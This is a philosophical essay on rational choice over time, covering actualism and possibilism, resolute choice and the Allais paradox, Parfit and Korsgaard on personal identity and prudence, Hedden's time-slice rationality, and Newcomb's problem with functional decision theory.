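Levi allows a deliberating agent to predict her own later choices, but she will be the one who makes them. Someone deciding whether to sign up for a marathon can forecast whether she will train for months, as she would the weather, or she can treat the training as part of what she is choosing now. Pettit's example of the unreliable book reviewer showed that what an agent should do under the choice rule can depend on which approach she takes.

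### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known case of this kind is older than Pettit's. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, call it Professor Procrastinate, and Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) had published a version in 1978. As Chung (2019) retells it in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off, and nobody would review the book at all. He is able to write the review, but he wouldn't. Suppose the possible results have these values:

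| What Procrastinate does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that someone else reviews the book | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

Actualists think the value of an action depends on what the agent *would* go on to do. Procrastinate would not write the review, so accepting is worth 0 and he should decline. Possibilists think he should do whatever is part of the best course he *could* follow over the rest of his life. He could accept and write, which is worth 10, so he should accept.

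If Procrastinate has probability p of writing the review, an actualist can value accepting at 10p and advise him to accept when p is above 0.5. For a possibilist, p makes no difference as long as Procrastinate can write it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do. They disagree about which of those things count as options.

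The main argument for actualism is that someone who follows the possibilist's advice can bring about the worst result. If Procrastinate accepts because he ought to, the book gets no review, and possibilists would still tell him to accept even if someone would die without the review. Christopher Woodard gives an example about self-interest, in which Smith would benefit from a trip but is so afraid of flying that she wouldn't board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that this doesn't affect whether she should buy one. Michael Zimmerman replies that what matters in both cases is what the agent can control. His reply is consistent, but it implies that Smith should buy a ticket she won't use.

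Possibilists can add that Procrastinate also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write the review. They can even agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, he ought to turn right, but we shouldn't tell him to. The comparison explains why a friend might give false advice, but it doesn't help Procrastinate, who has to decide for himself how to answer the invitation.

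Possibilists argue that a bad character shouldn't excuse anyone from a duty. Procrastinate could easily write the review, and on the actualist view he doesn't have to accept it only because he would neglect it. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today, but will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today. Actualists have to say that he should kill someone today, even though he could refrain on both days.

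Possibilists can be too lenient as well. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. He *could* play video games tonight and still give the money tomorrow, and that would be just as good. So possibilists permit him to play, even though he will keep the money if he does.

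Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept both answers about Procrastinate. He ought to decline if his options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if his options are whole courses of action. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". They therefore deny that if someone ought to accept *and* write, then he ought to accept.

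Procrastinate can't both decline and accept, so it looks as if he must fail to do something he ought to do. In their reply, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces, Jackson and Pargetter point out that he could accept and write. If he did, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would have had no obligation to decline. This removes the contradiction, but he still has two different verdicts on how to answer the invitation.

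### What a present intention can secure

On a middle view called securitism, a later action is an option only if some intention the agent could form now would lead to it. Goldman proposed an early version in 1978, and Douglas Portmore has developed a more detailed one.

Suppose Procrastinate will put the review off whatever he intends today. Then the course worth 10 is not an option. He has to choose between 5 and 0, so he should decline. Suppose instead that if he accepted, he would promise falsely, already intending not to write, but that if he decided today to accept *and* write, he would do both. Then the course worth 10 is an option, and he should take it. A simple actualist would still tell him to decline, because he wouldn't write if he accepted. Securitists seem right to reject this excuse, since it depends on an intention he can change immediately.

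Goldman has another argument against treating one's present choices as fixed. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Her best option is to stay in her lane without accelerating, but she is about to change lanes without accelerating. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she should accelerate to disrupt traffic less. Since she isn't going to accelerate, it seems she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she will accelerate into the truck. Goldman concludes that Jones shouldn't take either part of her current behaviour as given, much as Spohn and Levi reject act credences.

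Securitists face a version of the murderer case too. If no intention the murderer could form today would stop him from killing ten people tomorrow, they have to tell him to kill one today. Their advice can also change with time. In a case like one of Jacob Ross's, kidnappers will corrupt the character of Sally, a good person. Whatever she intends now, she will kill at least one person five years from now, and the best intention she can form would limit the killings to one. When the time comes, however, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore's view therefore implies that she ought now to kill one person in five years, although once the five years have passed she ought to kill nobody.

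Ross avoids this by requiring Sally, at each time, to do the best she can *then*. A securitist could reply that she should treat the parts of her future she can't yet secure as she would treat another person's future, which is close to Brian Hedden's time-slice view. That seems a sensible way for her to plan, and if she could hide the weapons today, she should. But we can plan around the prediction that she will kill someone without telling her to do it, just as we wouldn't tell a stranger to commit a murder because we had predicted it.

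These views differ about who is choosing. For possibilists, it is the planner of a whole life, whose options include all her later actions. For simple actualists, it is the agent at this moment, who must take her later actions as given, like other facts about the world. For securitists, it is also the agent at this moment, but her options include the later actions that her present intentions can secure.

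### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists represent a series of choices as a tree that branches at decision nodes, where the agent chooses, and at chance nodes, where something outside her control determines what happens. Procrastinate accepts or declines at his first decision node, and if he accepts, he reaches a second where he writes the review or doesn't. Suppose he now wants to write it, but will prefer a free evening by the time he reaches the second node.

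- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, takes its first step, and chooses afresh at the next node. Procrastinate accepts because he plans to write, then takes the evening off. The result is worth 0.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at later nodes and picks the best course that is left. Procrastinate predicts that he won't write, so he declines and gets 5.
- A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would have chosen differently at a later node without the plan. Procrastinate accepts, writes the review and gets 10.

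Resolute choice gives the best result, but it is available to Procrastinate only if his plan will actually influence him that evening. If a sophisticated chooser knew that his plan would influence him, he could also accept. So whether Procrastinate can choose resolutely depends largely on the same facts as whether a securitist would count writing as an option.

Procrastinate's plan fails because his preferences change. An agent can also depart from her plan when all that changes is what she knows. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses this using a famous example due to the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows:

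| Ticket drawn | Lottery A | Lottery B | Lottery C | Lottery D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 89** | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| **90 to 99** | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| **100** | $0 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is certain, and C to D, because the prize is much bigger and the chance of winning only slightly smaller. No assignment of utilities to the amounts of money allows both preferences. If $0 has utility 0, preferring B to A requires

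0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million)

and preferring C to D requires the opposite.

In a version that Thoma adapts from the economist Mark Machina, Frieda has these preferences and faces the choice between C and D in two stages. First she learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, she gets nothing. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she prefers the plan to gamble, which amounts to lottery C. But if she reaches the choice, she will prefer the certain million. Suppose she can also pay $1,000 before the draw to bind herself to gambling, and she thinks getting C instead of D is worth that price.

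| | Before the draw | If the ticket is 90–100 | Lottery she has faced overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Plans to gamble and doesn't pay | Takes the $1 million | D |
| **Sophisticated** | Pays to bind herself | Gambles | C, less $1,000 on every ticket |
| **Resolute** | Plans to gamble and doesn't pay | Gambles | C |

The naive Frieda believes that she is the planner of the whole tree, but at each node she acts only on what she prefers there. The sophisticated Frieda knows that she can choose only at the present node, and she pays to restrict the person who will choose later. The resolute Frieda is the planner of the whole tree and treats the later choice as one she has already made.

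### Hammond's conditions

The economist Peter Hammond thinks the trouble lies in Frieda's original preferences. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the main principles of expected utility from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the conditions and explains that the rivals of expected utility put an agent at risk of revising her plans when nothing unforeseen has happened. When the probabilities are known, there are four conditions:

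- Unrestricted domain: the agent has a way of choosing in every possible finite tree.
- Consistency: at any node of a larger tree, she chooses as she would if the tree began at that node.
- Consequentialism: the consequences she ends up with depend only on which consequences are feasible, and not on the shape of the tree.
- Continuity: her behaviour doesn't jump when probabilities change very slightly.

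The first three already exclude preferences that go in a circle. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and has to end up with one of the three. If a tree leaves the choice between x and y until last, she can't end up with y, because she would choose x at the last node. If it leaves y and z until last, she can't end up with z, and if it leaves z and x, she can't end up with x. By consequentialism, she has to end up with the same thing in all three trees, since the same things are feasible in each, but each of x, y and z is ruled out in one of them.

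A similar argument gives the independence axiom, the principle that Frieda violates. Let L, M and N be lotteries. With probability α, the agent gets to choose between L and M, and otherwise she gets N. By consistency, she chooses between L and M as if nothing had come before. By consequentialism, her choice also has to match the one she would make if she could only choose between the complete lotteries at the start. So

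αL + (1 − α)N is better than αM + (1 − α)N exactly when L is better than M.

For Frieda, α is 0.11, L is a certain $1 million, and M is a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If N is $1 million, the two complete lotteries are B and A. If N is $0, they are D and C. Since she prefers L to M, she has to prefer both B to A and D to C.

If we also assume continuity, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. With further assumptions, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) extends the argument to cases where the agent doesn't start with known probabilities.

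Consistency requires the agent to choose at a later node as if she had no past. In his 2022 paper, Hammond builds this into the definition of behaviour, so that what the agent does at a node depends only on the tree that starts there, which he says is in effect a "fresh" tree. When Frieda gets to choose, the rest of the tree is the same whether tickets 1–89 would have paid $1 million or nothing. Consistency therefore requires her to make the same choice in both cases, regardless of her earlier plan or the risk she has already taken.

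So Hammond's chooser is the agent at the current node. But consequentialism also requires the choices made at successive nodes to produce what a planner would have chosen at the start. Frieda can't meet both requirements while keeping her preferences, but someone who maximises expected utility can, because they would make the same choices at each node as they would when planning at the start.

### Letting the past count

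In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects the idea that an agent should ignore risks she has already borne. On his approach, Frieda's preferences at the later node come from her original preferences over complete lotteries. If tickets 1–89 would have paid $1 million, she takes the certain million, and if they would have paid nothing, she gambles. She chooses differently in trees that look identical, but she carries out her plan each time and doesn't need to pay anyone to bind her.

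Frieda never evaluated the tickets separately, so if we ask her to start halfway through the tree, we are assuming the principle that Hammond set out to prove. This seems a good objection to using his theorem against people with her preferences, though it may look odd for her to care about a risk that is now over.

Edward McClennen, who defends resolute choice, agrees with Hammond that it would be irrational for Frieda to abandon the plan she preferred. But he argues that she can avoid this by carrying the plan out, without changing her preferences between the original lotteries. Teddy Seidenfeld accepts that she will abandon the plan but denies that this is irrational, since she never had a better course available. So McClennen takes the chooser to be the planner, while Seidenfeld takes it to be the agent at each node.

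Hammond thinks most critics, apart from Machina and McClennen, haven't understood the theory. He thinks many objections disappear once we include more in the consequences. For example, if winning nothing would be more painful after missing out on a likely million, we can count the disappointment as part of the outcome. The two trees then no longer offer Frieda the same consequences, so consistency doesn't require her to make the same choice in both. But Thoma points out that we can imagine someone who cares only about the money and still has Frieda's preferences.

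Perea examines how far this approach can be applied in games. A player can count as consequences both what others would have done, as with Barbara and the slammed door, and what *he himself* would have done at points that other players' moves kept the game from reaching. But a strategy in this model doesn't specify what the player would do at points his own choices have ruled out, so if Procrastinate declines, whether he would have written the review can't be one of the consequences. Game theorists usually leave out such unrealised actions and assign a utility to each sequence of moves that could occur.

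Perea shows that assigning utilities to consequences can require more than the original idea that only consequences matter, because utilities also require strengths of preference to add up. If a player prefers x to y with strength 2, and y to z with strength 3, he has to prefer x to z with strength 5. Perea constructs a game with three players who don't all see each other's earlier moves. One player cares only about consequences, but no utility function on the sequences of moves fits his preferences. The two ideas coincide if everyone sees all past moves, given some technical assumptions. In this model a player ranks whole strategies, so the chooser is a planner. Actions that are never taken can matter because the players' strategies specify some of them.

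### Advice for people who want to be steady

Thoma thinks the dispute over Frieda depends on what her ends are. If she values the lotteries themselves, and not only the money they might bring, then gambling served her ends before the draw and taking the million serves them afterwards, so we can't show that she has made a mistake. If she values only the outcomes, paying $1,000 for something she could have had free is a mistake. But she can avoid that mistake by sticking to her plan, even without the preferences that expected utility requires.

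Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, extends this argument to the other core requirements of decision theory, including the requirement not to have circular preferences. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x might start with z and pay a little to swap it for y, then for x, and then for z again. She ends up with what she started with and less money. Judged by her preferences between these things, every trade served her ends. Thoma proposes judging her instead by her more basic desires for features of the outcomes, and by that standard she has usually done badly. But to avoid the loss, she only has to refuse one trade, even though she would prefer what it offers, or change her preferences for a moment, and she can keep her circular preferences the rest of the time.

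Thoma concludes that the core requirements bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. Someone who wants this has a reason not to make such exceptions. Frieda, for example, would have to choose differently in two trees that look the same from where she stands. She may not mind doing so, in which case Hammond's conditions do not bind her.

The argument also changes what we can say to Procrastinate when he would rather have the evening off. If his preferences at the time set the standard, we can't easily show that he should stick to his plan. But if he still wants the book to get a good review, his preference for a free evening may not reflect what he wants overall. He then has a reason to write the review that doesn't depend on his having planned to, and it applies to the agent at that node as much as to the planner who accepted.

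## Must the agent be a person who lasts through time?

The same professor accepts the book and later would rather have the evening off, which is partly why his first choice seems to commit him. This fact isn't part of the choice rule, but if the rule's ranking depends on the chooser's own welfare, it must specify whose future welfare counts as the chooser's. Derek Parfit thought that we misunderstand what makes a future person the same as the chooser, and that this mistake affects how much a rational person has to care about her own future.

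### Parfit on prudence

Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, distinguishes two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Complex View, identity consists only in continuities of memory, character, intention and so on, which rest on the continuity of the body. On the Simple View, which he thinks most people hold, identity is a further fact that either holds or doesn't. He compares people to nations. Once we know how England's people, culture and political system have continued since Saxon times, there is nothing left to discover about whether it is still England, and on the Complex View the same is true of a person.

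Parfit assumes the Complex View and asks what it implies for prudence, the theory that each of us should do whatever will be best for herself. Joseph Butler thought that on such a view it would be a mistake to care about tomorrow at all. Parfit thinks this goes too far, because if there is no further fact, the continuities may be what matters most. He rejects only the claim that a rational person must be equally concerned about every part of her future.

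He claims that some of the connections between a person now and herself later come in degrees. She will probably share more memories, tastes and ambitions with herself next month than with herself in fifty years. He also claims that it isn't irrational to think an important relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree, as we do with friendship. He concludes that it isn't irrational for her to care less about the years to which she is less closely connected.

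An obvious reply is that all of her future is equally *hers*. Parfit agrees but thinks this is trivial on the Complex View. In one sense, all my relatives are equally my relatives, including the birds outside my window. But some are closer than others, so my cousins can't claim as much of my estate as my children just because they are equally my relatives.

Parfit's discount depends on how much these connections weaken, not on time itself, so he thinks it will seldom apply over the near future. He doesn't say that anyone *must* care less about old age. In his example, a young man expects his character and ambitions to change, so he spends money that would have done him more good later. If the money would bring him 10 units of welfare now or 15 at seventy, and he gives his old age a weight below 2/3, spending it now ranks higher by his own weighted welfare. Spending it is against the young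 man's interests, but Parfit doesn't think this makes him irrational. He suggests that it may instead be morally wrong, because it reduces the sum of benefits minus burdens, whoever bears them.

### A person who divides

The young man is clearly the person who will be seventy, but Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* describes a case in which it is unclear who the agent, here called Ava, will be later. A machine in New York will scan and destroy her body, and two exact duplicates will appear, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Each will have all of Ava's memories and plans.

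Suppose that Ava has one free evening before this happens. She can go to a concert, which is worth 5 to her. Or she can arrange a job for Lefty and a room for Righty, which is worth 6 to Lefty, 3 to Righty and nothing to Ava that evening. An impartial ranking compares 9 with 5 and tells her to make the arrangements. If she ranks by her own welfare, the answer depends on who she will be:

| Who Ava will be | Concert | Arrangements | What she should do |
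|---|---|---|---|
| **Only Lefty** | 5 | 6 | Make the arrangements |
| **Only Righty** | 5 | 3 | Go to the concert |
| **Both** | 5 | 9 | Make the arrangements |
| **Neither** | 5 | 0 | Go to the concert |

Lefty and Righty are equally continuous with Ava, so nothing makes one of them Ava rather than the other. If Ava is both, then Lefty is Righty, and one person is living in two cities without knowing, in each city, what she is doing in the other. On the Complex View, Ava already knows all the facts, so she has nothing left to be uncertain about. This is an objection to treating the question as an ordinary uncertainty and giving "only Lefty" and "only Righty" a probability of 1/2 each, which would make the arrangements worth 4.5.

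According to Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Parfit later held that a future person is you only if nobody else is continuous with you at that time. On this view, Ava will be neither woman, so she should go to the concert. Yet if the machine in San Francisco broke down, she would be Lefty and should make the arrangements. It is hard to believe that a second duplicate should end Ava's concern for the first. Parfit could reply that identity isn't what matters, since he thought psychological connectedness and continuity were what fundamentally mattered. If Ava counts the welfare of anyone who is fully continuous with her as she would count her own, she gets 9 again. But the beneficiary of this ranking is now whoever stands in a certain relation to her, which could be two people rather than one person called "Ava".

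Ava is still clearly the one choosing. She has one evening, and her decision settles how she spends it. She can also plan for Lefty to turn up for work. On the securitist view, Lefty's turning up is one of Ava's options if her intention tonight would lead to it. That depends on whether Lefty would act on the intention, not on whether Lefty *is* Ava.

### Korsgaard on having one body and one life

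In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard supposes that Parfit is right and that no deep fact makes her the same subject as whoever will occupy her body in the future. She argues that she still has practical reasons to regard herself as the same *agent*.

She begins with a single moment. You may be reading, tapping your foot and feeling thirsty, and it isn't obvious what makes all this the activity of one person. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither would get anything done until they agreed. So you are one agent now because you have to act and have only one body to act with. You also deliberate as though you were something over and above your desires that chooses between them. She later developed this idea into her account of action as self-constitution.

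Much of what people choose also takes time. Careers, friendships and even healthy habits presuppose an agent who continues to exist, and someone carrying out a plan has to identify with whoever will carry out the rest of it. Korsgaard therefore reverses the usual explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She thinks even a trivial action takes the agent some way into the future, so we can't make clear sense of an agent who exists only in the present. Parfit compares a person to a nation, but she would compare a person to a state. People with a shared history may form a nation, but they form a state only by adopting a way to make decisions and plan together.

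Groups can do this too, and Korsgaard accepts that agents come in different sizes. The human body is the basic unit of agency only because of the technology we have. Ava is therefore one agent until the machine destroys her body. Lefty and Righty will then each have a body and a life to lead, but they could coordinate to act as one agent for some purpose.

This is a convincing account of the chooser. Someone deciding whether to write a book review has to think of the decision as settling what *she* will do over the following weeks. But the account doesn't restore equal concern for one's whole future. If the young man has no plans beyond fifty, Korsgaard's argument gives him little reason to identify with himself at seventy. She says herself that an agent still has to decide whether the thought "that person will be me" has any special force. However, she does change which connections count,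 because on her view someone can change drastically and remain the same person if she brings about the changes herself. So the young man may be more closely tied to his old age than Parfit's measure suggests, if he chooses his new ambitions.

### Hedden on time-slices

Hedden thinks that norms of rationality apply to people only as they are at a particular moment. His thesis has two parts. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time don't directly depend on those you have at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. The paper covers only belief, but his 2015 book, *Reasons without Persons*, applies the idea to "how you rationally ought to be at a time", a phrase Lenman quotes in *Reasons without Humans*.

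Cases like Ava's are one motivation. If Lefty wakes up and sees rain on the window, we can say what she ought to believe about the weather from her evidence alone, without deciding whether she is Ava.

The other is a moderate internalism, which holds that what you ought to believe depends only on your present mental states. Hedden supports it with a case from Frank Arntzenius. A traveller goes to Shangri La through the mountains because a fair coin landed heads. If it had landed tails, she would have gone by sea, and on her arrival the guardians would have replaced her memory of the voyage with a memory of travelling through the mountains. On the way, she is certain that she is in the mountains. Once she arrives, she should be only 50% confident that she came that way, because she would have the same memories in either case. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, she should instead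 remain certain, because she has learned nothing new about her route.

The argument from puzzle cases may prove too much, because it can also be unclear who counts as one agent at a single time, as Korsgaard's divided brain shows. Judgments of rationality depend on this too, since one agent who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is irrational, while two agents who disagree about it need not be. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden proposes that there are vastly more agents than we usually notice, and that our purposes determine which of them to consider. But if we can use our purposes to pick out an agent at a moment, we can perhaps use them to pick out one who lasts for years.

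Hedden's thesis conflicts with a well-known argument for norms that link choices over time. Suppose a woman thinks it 50% likely that her barometer will fall, and 75% likely to rain if it does. If it does fall, however, she will think rain only 65% likely. A bookmaker offers her Bets 1 and 2 together in the morning, and then offers Bet 3 if the barometer falls. With Hedden's figures, in dollars, the results are:

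| | Barometer falls, rain | Barometer falls, no rain | Barometer doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| **Bet 2** | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| **Bet 3** | −35 | +65 | Not offered |
| **Total** | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each bet looks fair to her when the bookmaker offers it, and he adds a cent to each offer, so by the choice rule she should accept every time. If she does, she loses about $5 whatever happens.

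Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the morning, the woman would expect Bet 3 to lose $10 if the barometer fell (0.75 × −35 + 0.25 × 65). Once it has fallen, she expects the morning's bets to lose $5 (0.65 × 25 − 0.35 × 75 + 5). So at each time she would like her other self to refuse. We don't usually call two prisoners irrational because their choices together leave them both worse off, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't assume that two time-slices are different.

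In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) applies the same idea to action, arguing that an agent's only options are the decisions she can make now. Nobody ever has the option of taking all three bets, so we can't judge the sequence as rational or irrational. A plan like the resolute chooser's can then matter only through its effect on her state of mind when she next chooses.

Hedden can still criticise the woman's beliefs. He thinks a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief, so her figures of 75% and 65% can't both be right. It is less clear what he can say about someone whose preferences change, since it seems fine to want an apple at one time and a banana at another.

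### The trader and the reasoner

*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) begins with a trader who pays a nickel to swap his banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back. He ends up with his original banana and two fewer nickels. Suppose that at first the apple is worth three nickels more to him than the banana, and that later the banana is worth three nickels more than the apple. Each trade then gains him two nickels' worth of value by his preferences at the time, so the choice rule requires him to make both trades.

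The time-slice view can criticise the first trade if he saw the second one coming. Let p be his probability of swapping back. By his original preferences, he gains two nickels if he keeps the apple and loses two if he doesn't, so the first trade is worth

2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p

This is negative if p is above 1/2, in which case he should have kept his banana. If p is lower, he made no mistake on this view and was just unlucky in what he came to want.

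Many people would still think him foolish. Doody explains this with two game shows, each with a beach holiday in one box and a ski holiday in another. In the first, you put a $50 voucher in the beach box, then come to prefer skiing and take the ski box. In the second, a die determines which holiday is in which box. You put the voucher in the box that probably contains the holiday you want, but the die puts that holiday in the other box, so you take that one. You give up $50 both times, but only the first case looks irrational. Doody thinks this is because you could have hidden that you changed your mind by taking the box with the voucher, whereas nothing you did after the die landed would have hidden your bad luck.

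Doody argues that people have a standing desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. By swapping back, the trader spoils a story he could have told, so at the second trade he had a reason to keep the apple. The chooser is still the trader at that moment, and the lasting person matters only as the subject of the story he wants to be able to tell. This explains why the second trade looks bad, but a trader who cared only about fruit and nickels would have no such reason. Doody replies that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such a trader. That may be right, but it makes his explanation hard to test.

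Podgorski (2016) accepts Impartiality but defends norms that apply over time. As Hedden describes the challenge, mental processes such as reasoning take time, and we can judge whether someone carries them out rationally. Applying the choice rule is one such process. The woman with the umbrella has to work out what each option is worth before she decides, and she may not have the whole calculation in mind at any one moment.

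In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden replies that Podgorski's particular cases are unconvincing, but allows that there might be norms for reasoning, provided they derive from more basic norms for time-slices. This preserves the thesis, but someone who works through the choice rule still has to last as long as the calculation takes, which is far shorter than Korsgaard's "one life to lead" or the span that prudence requires.

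### Can weakening connections justify caring less?

Parfit's discount can also lead to a series of bad trades. Ahmed first illustrates this with exaggerated figures. Alice can expect 60 units of welfare on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 60 | 60 |
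| **After Monday's trade (gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday)** | 40 | 90 |
| **After Tuesday's trade (gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday)** | 50 | 50 |

She accepts both trades and is worse off on both days. Someone who cared equally about both days would accept Monday's trade, refuse Tuesday's and end up with 130 units in total.

Ahmed notes that foresight wouldn't help Alice. If she knows on Monday that she will accept Tuesday's trade either way, her options are to end with 50 and 50 or with 70 and 20. On Monday she values these at 90 (50 + 0.8 × 50) and 86 (70 + 0.8 × 20), so she still makes the first trade.

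Alice avoids this problem if she always discounts a delay of a given length by the same factor, however far off it is. Ahmed argues that Parfit's reasoning rules this out, because different connections break at different rates. Suppose that half of Alice's concern for her future rests on memories, of which she loses 50% a day, and half on character traits, of which she loses 20% a day. The share of her present connections that remains after T days is

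C(T) = 0.5 × 0.5^T + 0.5 × 0.8^T

This gives C(1) = 0.65, C(2) = 0.445 and C(3) = 0.3185. She discounts a one-day delay that begins tomorrow by a factor of 0.445/0.65, or about 0.68, and one that begins the day after by a factor of 0.3185/0.445, or about 0.72. The factor rises because the memories are lost first, leaving mostly the more durable traits. On Monday she therefore applies 0.72 to the delay from Wednesday to Thursday, and on Tuesday she applies 0.68 to the same delay.

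Even this small difference is enough for someone to exploit her. If she starts again with 60 units for Wednesday and 60 for Thursday, she will give up 20 on Wednesday for 28 on Thursday. On Tuesday she will give up 29 on Thursday for 19.9 on Wednesday, which leaves her with 59.9 for Wednesday and 59 for Thursday. Ahmed admits that these rates of loss are unrealistically fast, but any mixture of faster and slower rates has the same effect. Adding a fixed weight for continuity doesn't help, because it works like a connection that never breaks.

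The argument assumes that Alice is always equally patient. She could escape exploitation by becoming more patient as she gets older, but Ahmed asks why the length of her past should affect how much she cares about her future. He also assumes that each connection is equally likely to break on any day. Someone might object that nobody knows how quickly her own memories and traits will fade. Ahmed replies that Parfit's standard should also apply to people who do know, and that Alice only needs to know that some connections outlast others.

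Ahmed says being exploitable gives us a reason to call Alice irrational, but he doesn't claim it proves she is. Hedden would reject even the weaker claim. He argues that a bias towards some times over others isn't irrational merely because it leads someone to act to her own disadvantage over time. On his view, Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday are in another prisoner's dilemma.

Even so, Alice's loss is harder to accept than the young man's. He has more in his youth and less in his old age, so part of his life gains. Alice has less on both Wednesday and Thursday, and on each day she traded, she would have preferred to keep what she started with. We can criticise this result without assuming that she is the same person throughout. If one stranger had made Monday's trade, another had made Tuesday's, and two more had received the welfare on Wednesday and Thursday, both recipients would still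 have ended up with less.

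## If the same decision procedure runs in several places, how many actions am I choosing?

Lefty and Righty leave the machine with the same memories, plans and way of deciding. If they wake in identical rooms and face identical choices, they will choose alike, although neither can affect the other. When Lefty works out what would follow from her action, she can treat Righty's choice as a fact about the world, like the weather, or she can treat both choices as results of one decision that she is making now. Decision theorists have mostly approached this question through Newcomb's problem, where the agent's decision procedure also runs in the mind of someone who predicts her.

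### Newcomb's problem and the copy's dilemma

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

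The evidential formula treats the choice as news about what the predictor did:

EU(only B) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So the agent should take only box B. Under the causal formula, her choice can't change what is already in the box. If p is her probability that box B is full, then

EU(only B) = 1,000,000p

EU(both) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

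Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever p is. Causal theorists know that people who take one box tend to leave richer. They usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person isn't at fault for meeting such a predictor.

We can replace the predictor with an exact copy of the agent in another room. Each of them cooperates or defects, and each cares only about her own money. The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure:

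| | Copy cooperates (box B is full) | Copy defects (box B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates (takes only B)** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects (takes both)** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever her copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each. An evidential agent cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her copy cooperates too, and they get $1,000,000 each. Both agents think that they choose one action and their copy chooses another. They disagree only about whether an agent's own action should count as evidence about her copy's.

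### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should instead treat the output of her decision procedure as the object of choice. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both will display 7336 because both results depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator causes the other's result. In the same way, the agent's action and her copy's action both depend on what their shared decision procedure outputs in this situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and the resulting theory "functional decision theory". Levinstein and Soares defend the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

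The theory keeps the general formula for expected utility but reads P_a(o) as the probability of o on the supposition that the agent's decision procedure outputs a, wherever the procedure runs. In the copy's dilemma, this rules out two of the four cells in the table. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both women cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "defect", she gets $1,000. So she should cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so the prediction varies with the procedure's output, and the values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

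Functional and evidential decision theory give the same figures here, but they can disagree. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes. The lesion doesn't contain a model of her reasoning, so she has no reason to think it would have been absent if her decision procedure had given a different output.

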